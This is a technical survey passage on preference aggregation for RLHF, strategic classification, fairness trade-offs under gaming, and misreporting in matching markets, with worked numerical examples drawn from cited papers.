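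*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also offers a limit on how much groups can gain by misreporting in equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness. This guarantee assumes that each group cares only about how often the system produces its favourite output, which excludes groups that would settle for a good second choice.

### Measuring a policy by its impact

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes linear rewards, but it studies how to combine weights rather than how to estimate them. It describes a policy by its "impact", a list of how much more of each feature the policy delivers than a coin toss would.

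Suppose software chooses which of two patients receives a kidney and faces two kinds of choice equally often. The table compares the first patient with the second.

| | Extra life-years gained | Extra years waiting | Chance of choosing the first patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 4 | −2 | 90% |
| Choice 2 | 2 | 6 | 70% |

Compared with a coin toss, the software's probability of picking the first patient is 0.4 higher in choice 1 and 0.2 higher in choice 2. The software's impact on life-years is (0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2)/2 = 1, and its impact on waiting time is (0.4 × −2 + 0.2 × 6)/2 = 0.2. Someone with weights of 1 on life-years and 0.5 on waiting time gets welfare of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1 from this policy. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1 gets 0.4.

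Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact's components, with fixed weights, so it is linear in the impact. It isn't linear in the model's parameters, because a choice that is already 99% likely can hardly become more likely. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set and that a model can reach any impact inside it. Maximising total welfare is then a linear optimisation problem, and a promise such as "nobody does worse than under a coin toss" becomes a linear constraint.

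### Which rules are strategyproof

One type of rule treats each choice the system will face as a separate vote. The software uses a person's reported weights only to work out which option she would pick. An extra vote for an option must never make the system less likely to choose it, and a unanimous vote must decide the outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every rule of this type is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting her weights. A person's welfare is the sum of her welfare from the separate choices, and reporting her weights honestly gives her the right vote in each one. Exaggerating them doesn't help, because each vote counts the same however large the weights behind it are.

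Random dictatorship is a special case in which each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, so it is strategyproof too. A single model can match the rule's impact to any desired accuracy, so the operator doesn't have to hold a draw for every decision. The model gives everyone the same average welfare as the draw would, though it may treat a particular pair of patients differently.

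But random dictatorship can perform worse here than the 1/k bound suggests, because welfare is measured relative to a coin toss and can be negative. Suppose one person would gain 5 from the first option and four people would each lose 1. The first option is better by a total of 1, but random dictatorship chooses it only a fifth of the time, less often than a coin toss would, so its welfare is negative. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship guarantees no positive share of the best possible welfare.

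They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, has the same effect as picking a random labeler for each choice and copying her answer. This is strategyproof if labelers always pick the option they prefer. It is not strategyproof if they choose with the randomness that the standard model assumes, because each labeler does better by answering more consistently than her true weights imply. Under that model, a labeler who values one option 1 unit more than the other would honestly pick it 73% of the time, but she gains by always picking it. Whether this is a lie depends on why people answer inconsistently. If they do so by mistake, a labeler who always picks the option she prefers may just be more careful.

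Another rule maximises total welfare while keeping each person's welfare from falling below a floor. In effect, it gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't prove that this rule is strategyproof, and in general it isn't. Suppose a food charity uses software to make two kinds of choice, which arise equally often, and nobody may do worse than under a coin toss. Two members prefer the first option by 1 in both. A third member, Ruth, dislikes the first option by 1 in choice 1 but prefers it by 3 in choice 2. If everyone is honest, the software always picks the first option, and Ruth's average welfare relative to a coin toss is (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.5. If she claims to prefer it by only 0.5 in choice 2, always picking the first option would appear to put her below the floor. The software then picks it only 75% of the time in choice 1,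 and her true welfare rises to (−0.25 + 1.5)/2 = 0.625.

### Results on four sets of real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one group or another. The food data came from 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue, and the language-model data from 2,387 labelers. The table shows the share of the maximum total welfare lost under random dictatorship. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, so 0.66 means an average split of 83% to 17%. The last column comes from a separate check and shows how often a linear model correctly predicted choices it had not been fitted to.

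| Decision | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The losses are smaller when majorities are larger. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that losses stayed limited because the extreme disagreements behind the worst case did not arise. They add that people in the kidney and food data mostly disagreed about how much each feature matters, not about whether it is good or bad. This kind of disagreement cannot explain the whole pattern, because random dictatorship lost more on food donations than on language-model responses, where people often also disagreed about whether a feature is good or bad.

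The result for trolley problems is the least reliable. The linear model scored 1.01 on a common measure of error in probability forecasts, worse than the 0.69 scored by a model that always predicts 50%. The weights for individual people were therefore poor estimates, and some of the apparent disagreement may be noise.

On the language-model data, some labelers did worse than they would have under a coin toss when the system maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or used random dictatorship. Guaranteeing each labeler a minimum level of welfare prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people, which moved the policy away from what everyone else wanted.

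The comparison leaves out majority voting on each choice, which is also strategyproof and might lose less than random dictatorship when people's preferences are about equally strong. It also assumes that the recorded choices are honest. The table therefore shows how much random dictatorship loses, but not how much damage it would prevent by removing the incentive to lie.

### Paying for honest feedback

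Payments could also give labelers a reason to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two approaches. One adapts the VCG mechanism to training. The other, peer prediction, pays labelers based on how their answers relate to other people's, which is useful when nobody can check whether an answer is correct.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. VCG payments would also require labelers to put a monetary value on a chatbot's behaviour.

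Peer prediction can reward people for lying when their preferences differ. In its simplest form, a labeler earns a fee when her answer matches that of another labeler drawn at random. If 80% of labelers prefer A and say so, someone who prefers B has a 20% chance of earning the fee if she answers honestly and an 80% chance if she lies. Labelers could also all choose whichever answer appears first and earn the fee every time. More elaborate schemes correct for how common each opinion is, but a labeler who cares more about the resulting policy than about the fee may still lie.

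*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a platform that collects feedback over many rounds and is meant to give honest workers more long-term influence or payment than they would gain by lying. This fits workers who want influence or money for its own sake, but it doesn't cover a worker who builds up influence honestly and then uses it to change one decision that matters to her.

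### Whether labelers misreport

The case for worrying about strategic labelers is mainly theoretical. An and Du (2026) say in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that annotators can have incentives to misreport, but this doesn't show that they do. Kleine Buening and colleagues motivate their work with the possibility that labelers promote their own views, and support their algorithm with proofs rather than a study of labelers' behaviour. None of this shows how often real labelers misreport strategically, or how much they change the resulting systems.

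The risk of strategic lying probably depends on who the labelers are. If 2,387 people have equal weight, each controls about 0.04% of the vote, and few would study the training method to exploit that share. The 19 people in the food data each had about 5%, and some may have had a direct interest in where the food went. A coordinated group could have more influence than any individual, and strategyproofness as defined here protects only against people who lie alone. Odd answers are also hard to interpret because they can come from inattention as well as lying.

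### Losses with honest labelers

Even if everyone reports their preferences honestly, RLHF can fall far short of the best achievable average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this shortfall by "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means the policy may deliver only half of what was possible.

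Training on users' comparisons can favour the output with lower average utility, because comparisons understate strong preferences. In one model, utilities range from 0 to 1, and a user who values one output more than another by an amount D picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βD)), where a larger β means more decisive users. Suppose β is 5. For 30% of users, output X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. For the other 70%, Y is worth 0.2 and X is worth 0. X has the higher average utility, 0.30 against 0.14. But the first group picks X 99% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so X wins only 49% of comparisons. Training on these comparisons therefore favours Y, which has less than half the average utility of X.

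Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. At β = 5 the exact limit is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average utility. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Its Nash equilibrium is between two policies in a calculation, so it gives labelers no reason to be honest.

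For RLHF, the distortion is at least about β even when there is no limit on how far training can move the system from its original behaviour. Developers usually set such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If the two outputs in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, gives a more favourable assessment. It studies RLHF with capped rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs people compare and those the original system tends to produce. Without a mismatch, the distortion is proportional to β, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by asking people to compare outputs from the system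 it is about to train, although at β = 5 even the best method can lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

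## People who change their behaviour to suit the decision rule

Applicants for a loan, a job or a school place can influence a decision by changing the facts on which the system scores them, whereas labelers influence a system through the preferences they report. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their home, because studies have found that it correlates highly with success at school. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books is then a poor predictor of their child's success.

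### The operator moves first

Hardt and colleagues model this problem, known as strategic classification, as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their recorded features. Each person then changes those features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of the change. The operator wants to accept exactly the people who were qualified on their original features. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. At equilibrium, the operator chooses the rule that works best when everyone responds in their own interest.

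Hardt and colleagues give a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to come as close as the operator likes to the best accuracy possible against people who adapt. It works efficiently when the cost of a change can be calculated from one value for the starting point and another for the end point, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For costs in general, even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard. The guarantee also assumes that the operator knows the costs. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where the researchers modelled the gaming, the method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were inaccurate.

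In this game, every change raises a person's score without making them more suitable. In practice, people's changes often include real improvements. Paying off debts makes a borrower safer to lend to, while opening extra credit cards to raise a credit score does not. An operator that cancels the effect of every change also removes the reward for real improvement. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) propose that an outside body, such as a regulator, rate how desirable it is for people to improve each feature. The operator then limits the gap between groups in how strongly its rule encourages desirable improvements. In their experiments, this limit worsened the operator's results most when the groups already differed in the features that the outside body wanted people to improve.

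### One bar and two groups

Suppose applicants with a true score of 70 or more are qualified, and acceptance is worth 10 to every applicant. Coaching raises a person's recorded score but not their ability. Each extra point costs 1 for members of group A and 2 for members of group B. Assume that people who would break even get coached.

With a bar of 70, members of A can get in with a true score of 60, and members of B with 65. To cancel A's gaming, the operator raises the bar to 80. Members of A with a true score of 70 can still reach it by adding 10 points. Members of B can add only five, so they need a true score of 75. The same bar applies to everyone, but it excludes qualified members of B with true scores from 70 to 74.

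Suppose each group has ten people at every whole-number score from 60 to 79, so that 100 people in each group are qualified. The last two columns show the average cost of reaching the bar across all qualified people, including those who would choose not to reach it.

| Bar | Unqualified A who get in | Unqualified B who get in | Qualified B who miss out | Cost to qualified A | Cost to qualified B |
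|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5.5 | 11 |

Any bar from 75 to 80 produces 50 errors, all favouring A, because each either admits an unqualified member of A or rejects a qualified member of B. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) find the same pattern in a general model where changes are harder for one group and the operator must apply one rule to both. They compare this to American college admissions, where richer students can more easily pay for test preparation. Bars of 80 for A and 75 for B would remove all the errors in the example, but operators can seldom set different rules for different groups, especially when the law protects group membership.

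Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost to qualified people the "social burden". They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also increases this burden. In the example, raising the bar from 70 to 75 cuts errors from 150 to 50 but increases the burden from 0 to 2.25. Raising it again to 80 doesn't reduce errors further, but it increases the burden to 8.25 and widens the gap between the groups from 1.5 to 5.5. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against burden, which would usually put the bar between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one.

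Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave members of that group worse off. Suppose wrongful rejections cost the operator more than wrongful acceptances, so it sets the bar at 75. It then pays half of B's coaching costs, which lowers them to 1 a point. No errors would now result from a bar of 80, so the operator raises it to that level. A member of B at 72 used to spend 6 and now spends 8, and one at 76 used to spend nothing and now spends 4. Nobody in either group gains, but the operator does if the subsidy costs less than the 50 errors did. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist in their model.

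### A fairness constraint that backfires

A designer might try to protect B with a fairness constraint, such as equal acceptance rates. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restates a finding by Estornell and colleagues that, once people adapt, the gap between groups may be larger under a rule trained with such a constraint than under one trained without it.

Suppose the costs are the same as before, but the 100 members of each group have these true scores.

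| True score | Members of A | Members of B |
|---|---|---|
| 87 | 30 | 30 |
| 82 | 20 | 10 |
| 77 | 20 | 40 |
| 72 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 20 |

Before anyone adapts, a bar of 80 accepts 50 members of A and 40 of B, while a bar of 85 accepts 30 of each. A designer who wanted equal acceptance and checked only old data would choose 85. Once people adapt, the bar of 80 accepts 90 members of A and 80 of B, and the bar of 85 accepts 70 and 40. The gap is then 30 at the bar of 85, compared with 10 at the bar of 80. Members of A who score 77 can reach 85 by spending 8, but the 40 members of B with the same score would have to spend 16, which is too much for them.

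The reversal depends on the scores and the costs of adapting. If nobody could adapt, the bar of 85 would still give equal acceptance rates. A designer therefore has to test a fairness constraint on the behaviour expected after the rule takes effect, which requires estimating each group's costs.

### Calibration and equal error rates

Equal acceptance rates take no account of who is qualified, whereas error-rate balance requires acceptance rates to be equal across groups among qualified people, and also among unqualified people. Calibration requires a prediction to mean the same thing in every group. For example, if a lender estimates that some people have a 70% chance of repaying, 70% of those people should repay in each group. For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding condition is predictive parity, which requires accepted people to be equally likely to be qualified in every group.

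Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that, except in degenerate cases, error-rate balance is incompatible with conditions of this kind when groups have different base rates (the share of each group that is qualified).

For a yes-or-no decision, let T be the chance that a qualified person is accepted and F the chance that an unqualified person is. Among accepted people, the odds of being qualified are the odds in the whole group multiplied by T/F. If two groups have the same T and F but different base rates, the odds among their accepted members also differ, unless F is zero.

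Suppose a lender accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each of two groups, so the ratio of these rates, T/F, is 4. If 60% of applicants in the first group are qualified, acceptance raises the odds that an applicant is qualified from 1.5 to 6, so 86% of those accepted are qualified. If 30% are qualified in the second group, the share is only 63%. The lender could equalise these shares by being stricter with the second group, but qualified members of that group would then be less likely to get a loan.

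### Changing the base rates

Gaming cannot remove this conflict, because it changes people's recorded features but not who is qualified. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider incentives that do change outcomes. In their model, each person chooses whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying tax in full, and the system tries to detect who has complied. If a favourable decision is worth r, which they call the stakes, complying increases a person's expected payoff by r(T − F). People comply if their cost of complying is no more than that, so the operator can raise a group's base rate by increasing r.

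In their method, the operator first adds randomness to its decisions so that T and F are the same in both groups. It then sets different stakes for each group so that the same share of people complies in each. This makes the base rates equal, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies.

For example, let T be 0.8 and F be 0.2, and let the cost of complying be normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. People with negative costs would comply anyway. With stakes of 1, everyone with a cost up to 0.6 complies, which is 73% of X and 34% of Y. Among people who receive the favourable decision, 91% of X and 68% of Y have complied. If the operator raises Y's stakes to 2.67, 73% of each group complies, as do 91% of those in each group who receive the favourable decision. Error-rate balance and predictive parity then both hold,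 but the same decision is worth 2.67 times as much to a member of Y as to a member of X.

Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution, as they are here. The same stakes can equalise compliance if the two groups' distributions cross at a positive cost. In one of their examples, X has an average cost of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while Y has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Stakes high enough to persuade everyone with a cost up to 2 bring compliance to 84% in both groups. But if Y's average is −1, the distributions cross at a cost of −2. The operator can then equalise compliance with the same stakes only by penalising it, which lowers compliance from 50% in X and 84% in Y to 16% in both. Penn and Patty exclude this solution by adding a separate criterion that the rule must not discourage compliance.

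Several of the conditions are hard to meet. People must choose their behaviour in anticipation of the rule, so the method doesn't apply to medical diagnoses or crimes already committed. The operator must control the stakes and be free to vary them by group. Penn and Patty cite means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income as precedents, but a lender that set its terms by ethnic group would face anti-discrimination law.

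The operator must also know how the costs of complying, which are private, are distributed in each group. If Y's average cost in the example were 1.5 instead of 1, stakes of 2.67 would produce 54% compliance instead of 73%, and the conflict between the criteria would return. The rule in Penn and Patty's proof also gives the favourable decision to half of the people who don't comply. They offer it to show what is possible, not as a recommendation. The argument suits a tax authority that scales penalties to income much better than it suits a lender or a court.

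### Similar people on opposite sides of a bar

A rule can treat groups equally and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. Individual fairness limits this by requiring that the difference in treatment between two people be at most a fixed multiple of the difference in their features. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that when people adapt to the rule, a fixed cutoff score violates this condition, however large the multiple. Their proof assumes that some people cannot profitably reach the cutoff and that any difference in features changes the score at least proportionately.

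With a bar of 80 in the original example, a member of B with a true score of 74.9 would have to spend more than acceptance is worth to reach the bar, so she spends nothing and the operator rejects her. A member with a true score of 75 spends 10 and is accepted. Two people with almost the same true score therefore get opposite decisions, and only one of them spends anything.

A fixed bar separates similar people even when nobody adapts, so the result for decisions is less surprising than it may sound. Adaptation only moves the dividing line for B from 80 to 75. It also introduces a jump in spending, which offsets the jump in outcomes. The person at 75 spends 10 to get something worth 10, so she is no better off than the person at 74.9. The theorem also requires scores that can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If scores are whole numbers, a large enough multiple satisfies the condition.

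Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to draw the bar at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated. Suppose the operator draws it uniformly between 75 and 85 and announces the result before people adapt. A member of B with a true score of 70 then has no chance of reaching the bar profitably, one at 75 has a 50% chance, and one at 80 is certain to get in. Between 70 and 80, each extra point raises the chance of getting in by ten percentage points, so there is no sudden jump. However, people still spend money to reach the bar, and two identical people who apply under different draws can get different results.

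Randomness that comes after people act can remove the reason for gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a case in which noise in the recorded features leaves neither of two groups with any incentive to change them, although the groups have different costs. In the example with 200 people in each group, suppose the operator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 to each score and publishes a bar of 69.5. One extra point then increases the chance of acceptance by slightly less than ten percentage points at most. This increase is worth slightly less than 1, so coaching isn't worthwhile even for A.

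The operator would expect about 63 errors, compared with 50 under the best fixed bar, but the errors would fall equally on both groups and nobody would spend anything. However, an applicant with a true score of 74 would have a 13% chance of rejection through bad luck.

A promise of individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar decisions, can also show people how to game a rule. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that an applicant can copy the profile of someone who has already succeeded. Models in which each person responds only to the rule do not capture this.

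### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a scoring method that anticipates gaming on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya use phone records to judge who will repay, and at the time about 27% of adults had an outstanding loan from an app of this kind. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people according to what it inferred about them. The experiment had four parts:

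1. In some weeks, the app recorded how people used their phones without rewarding any change. A survey supplied their incomes and other characteristics.
2. In other weeks, it offered randomly assigned payments for changing one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. The responses showed how costly each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages and calls were easier than incoming ones.
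3. The researchers built two scoring rules for each characteristic. The standard rule used the behaviours that predicted it best when nobody had a reason to game. The robust rule used weights chosen to predict it best after people had responded to those weights.
4. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the rules and either showed them its weights or kept them hidden.

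In the income test, the standard rule deducted 0.395 US cents for each outgoing text. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, because people could easily send fewer texts. The other two characteristics were intelligence and overall phone activity. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, and the average payment was about $3.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
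| Income, weights hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income, weights shown | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| All three characteristics, weights hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| All three characteristics, weights shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Showing people the standard rule raised its error by 23% across the three characteristics. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency raises error by no more than about 8% for an operator that switches to the robust rule. They compare the robust rule with its weights shown (an error of 4.31) to the standard rule with its weights hidden (4.00). But the robust rule had the lowest error of the hidden rules in the experiment, at 3.80. An operator already using that rule in secret would see its error rise by 13% if it published the weights.

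The final comparison is also based on few observations. For income, it used 85 weeks of individual behaviour for each hidden rule, 91 for the visible standard rule and 74 for the visible robust rule. Even without gaming, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so neither rule was good at finding high earners. An average error also doesn't show who gained or lost. Gaming was an estimated 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th, so a rule could become more accurate overall and still disadvantage people who find gaming hard.

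The experiment does show that a designer can measure the costs that the theory takes as given, and do so without publishing the weights. Asking people to predict how participants would respond to the payments may be a cheaper way to estimate these costs. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, and the costs implied by their predictions were too low on average but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

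Björkegren and colleagues also cite evidence from government programmes. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Elsewhere, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

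### Keeping the rule secret

An operator could instead hide the rule and hope that nobody learns to game it. Hardt and colleagues object that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Björkegren and colleagues add that once some people know a rule, everyone in the market may learn it, so an operator cannot easily return to secrecy.

Secrecy also makes it harder for the operator to predict what people will do. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that if an operator assumes people know the rule when they only have an estimate of it, a small error in the estimate can cause a very large loss of accuracy. Suppose the operator in the coaching example secretly sets the bar at 80, but everyone believes it is 78. Anyone who can profitably reach 78 stops there, and the operator rejects them all. The operator makes 200 errors instead of the 50 it would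 make with a public bar, and the applicants have paid for coaching that didn't get them accepted.

Partial disclosure can narrow the gap between groups without helping either group. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study people who see a noisy version of a scoring rule. Suppose a score rises by 1 for each unit of some feature, and increasing the feature by d units costs d²/2 in group A and d² in group B. People see the weight of 1 with a random error of variance v and treat what they see as the true weight. On average, after costs, A gains (1 − v)/2 and B gains (1 − v)/4. When v = 1, the gap closes because neither group gains anything. With more noise, both lose, and A loses more because its members make larger changes in response to the same error.

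Avasarala and colleagues find that if people allow for the noise and combine what they see with prior beliefs, the gap stays bounded and is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. A designer should still check what each group gains, as well as the gap between them.

In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv and colleagues say that publishing a fairness constraint can cause reversals, while hiding it can reduce the number of qualified people accepted. As a compromise, they propose that the operator publish a list of constraints it might be using without revealing which one it has chosen. They also prove that people's beliefs converge on the true constraint over repeated decisions, so the secrecy is temporary. People who apply only once or twice, as many do for a mortgage or a university place, would have little chance to learn it.

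People judged by a rule also have a claim to know it, apart from any general duty to give reasons. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Knowing the rule helps people improve, since a borrower who doesn't know that late payments count against her has less reason to pay on time. A secret rule may also favour those who can afford advisers to work it out.

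These considerations favour secrecy mainly where adaptation is almost always gaming, as with spam filters. Where people could really improve, or where the decision matters greatly to them, a designer has good reason to remove features that are easy to fake, or give them less weight, and then publish the rule. The Kenyan results suggest that this need not make a system much less accurate, although they come from one app that already predicted income poorly. An operator that relies on secrecy must state that its guarantee assumes nobody will discover the rule.

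## Checking that participants and the operator act as the proof assumes

An operator may list every assumption behind its guarantee and still be wrong about some of them. It can test some assumptions before launch, for instance in a trial where the testers decide what each outcome is worth to each participant. Other false assumptions show up only in records of real use. The table lists the main checks.

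| Assumption | Before launch | After launch | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see that honesty is best | Run a trial with known payoffs | Look for reports that fit no plausible preference | Clearer advice; a mechanism with more obvious incentives |
| People know their options and can use them | Interview people from every group | Compare what each group asks for and gets | Information, transport, cheap appeals; a different goal |
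| People act alone, each under one name | Calculate what two people, or one person with two accounts, could gain | Look for rivals who take turns to win and accounts that share a payment card | Minimum prices; identity checks; fixed prices |
| Software serves its owner | Run it many times with known values | Repeat the test after every update | A simple agent that the operator supplies |
| The operator follows its own rules | Calculate what it could gain unnoticed | Enter test bids; audit the records | Public rules; penalties; cryptographic commitments |

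### Misreporting where honesty is best

A strategyproof mechanism makes honesty each participant's best strategy, but participants may not realise it. In the United States, graduating medical students rank the hospital programmes where they would like to train, and the National Resident Matching Program assigns them using a version of deferred acceptance that is strategyproof for students. Of the 579 students who answered a survey by Rees-Jones (2016), 17% said that their list did not show their true order of preference, and 5% gave a strategic reason. *Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) found that 88 of 140 students at one midwestern medical school would let their perceived competitiveness influence their list at least moderately.

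Researchers cannot verify people's preferences from a survey, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, gave 1,714 students a task with known payoffs, shortly after the deadline for their real lists. The students ranked five imaginary programmes, and the algorithm used in the real match assigned their places. The best programme paid a $50 gift card, the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50, and students who didn't match got $5. Each student also received a random test score that affected how the programmes ranked them. Whatever the score, the best list ranked the programmes from highest to lowest payment, but 23.3% of the students submitted something else. About two-thirds of these listed all five in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out.

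Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of this difference arose because students with low scores tended to misreport more and match less well, but a gap remained among students with similar scores.

Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, found the same kind of error in a real match. Applicants to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel can list the same programme twice, once with funding and once without. The funding is prestigious and carries no obligations, so hardly anyone could prefer the unfunded place. Yet of the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that could reveal the error, 137 (19.5%) put the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. Other misreports, such as ranking a second choice first, cannot be detected from the records. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic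 Matching Procedures*, the published version of this work, adds that surveys indicate these are also common.

### Whether the mistakes are costly

Some misreports are harmless. In the earlier example, deferred acceptance assigned Maya to Hill, Noor to Lake and Omar to Mill. If Noor thinks Hill is hopeless and leaves it off her list, the assignments stay the same. But if Maya makes the same mistake, she ends up at Mill, her last choice, although she had the highest priority at Hill. Omar then gets Hill, his first choice, instead of Mill, his last.

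In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11% of Hungarian college applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these errors changed the result, and those that did cost the applicant $6,600 on average. So roughly 1.4% to 2.1% of all applicants lost money, and the average loss across everyone who made the error was about $810 to $1,230.

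One interpretation is that applicants skip options they have almost no chance of getting. *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, an earlier version of the Hungarian study by Shorrer and Sóvágó, found that the error rate quadrupled when a reform made waivers harder to get in some programmes. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* concludes from the effect of selectivity that these choices respond to economic incentives. In Israel, applicants whom no programme was willing to accept were twice as likely as others to make the error, which did not affect their outcome.

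This explains why many of the errors do little harm, but some are still harmful. The applicants who lost $6,600 had misjudged their chances or misunderstood the rules. In the medical students' task, everyone had some chance at every programme, so a wrong list always lowered a student's expected earnings. Hassidim and colleagues also analysed a laboratory experiment in which people ranked cash prizes after receiving a hint about their place in the choosing order. They estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport after the worst hint as after the best. Misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings.

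Some people may also dislike rejection so much that an honest list really isn't best for them. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested a version of this by asking half the students, before they ranked the programmes, where they expected to match. The question made no significant difference, but such a reminder is a weak test of how people feel about a decision that will shape their career.

Harmless errors still matter if the operator treats the lists as evidence of demand. If it closes programmes that few people rank highly, it may close some that applicants wanted but thought they couldn't get. Errors can also favour some groups over others. Among the medical students, women were eight percentage points more likely than men to misreport.

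Better advice may help. Students who had used the matching programme's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank honestly. Advice from other students made no clear difference once Rees-Jones and Skowronek accounted for other factors. These are correlations, and careful students may be more likely both to read the website and to rank honestly. An operator could test whether the advice helps by giving it to a random half of its trial participants.

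The trial should also include a mechanism that is not strategyproof. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) compared deferred acceptance with two manipulable mechanisms that may be more efficient. Participants often misreported their preferences under all three, and the rates of honesty did not differ significantly. Parents and students misreported at similar rates, though students made more obvious errors. The lack of a significant difference between the mechanisms doesn't prove that the rates of honesty were equal, but a designer who has accepted a less efficient outcome in return for honesty should check that people are more honest.

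### Making honesty obvious

Some strategyproof mechanisms are easier to understand than others. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder. If she bids 10, her worst result is losing and getting 0. If she bids 12, her best result is gaining 10, when everyone else bids 0. Bidding 10 is the dominant strategy, but comparing these two results doesn't show it. She has to compare both bids against each possible rival bid and notice that 12 never does better than 10.

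An ascending auction is simpler. The price rises until only one bidder is left, and she pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. A bidder who values the item at 10 gets 0 if she leaves at a price of 6, and never less than 0 if she stays and plans to leave at 10. Once the price passes 10, staying can never give her more than the 0 she gets by leaving.

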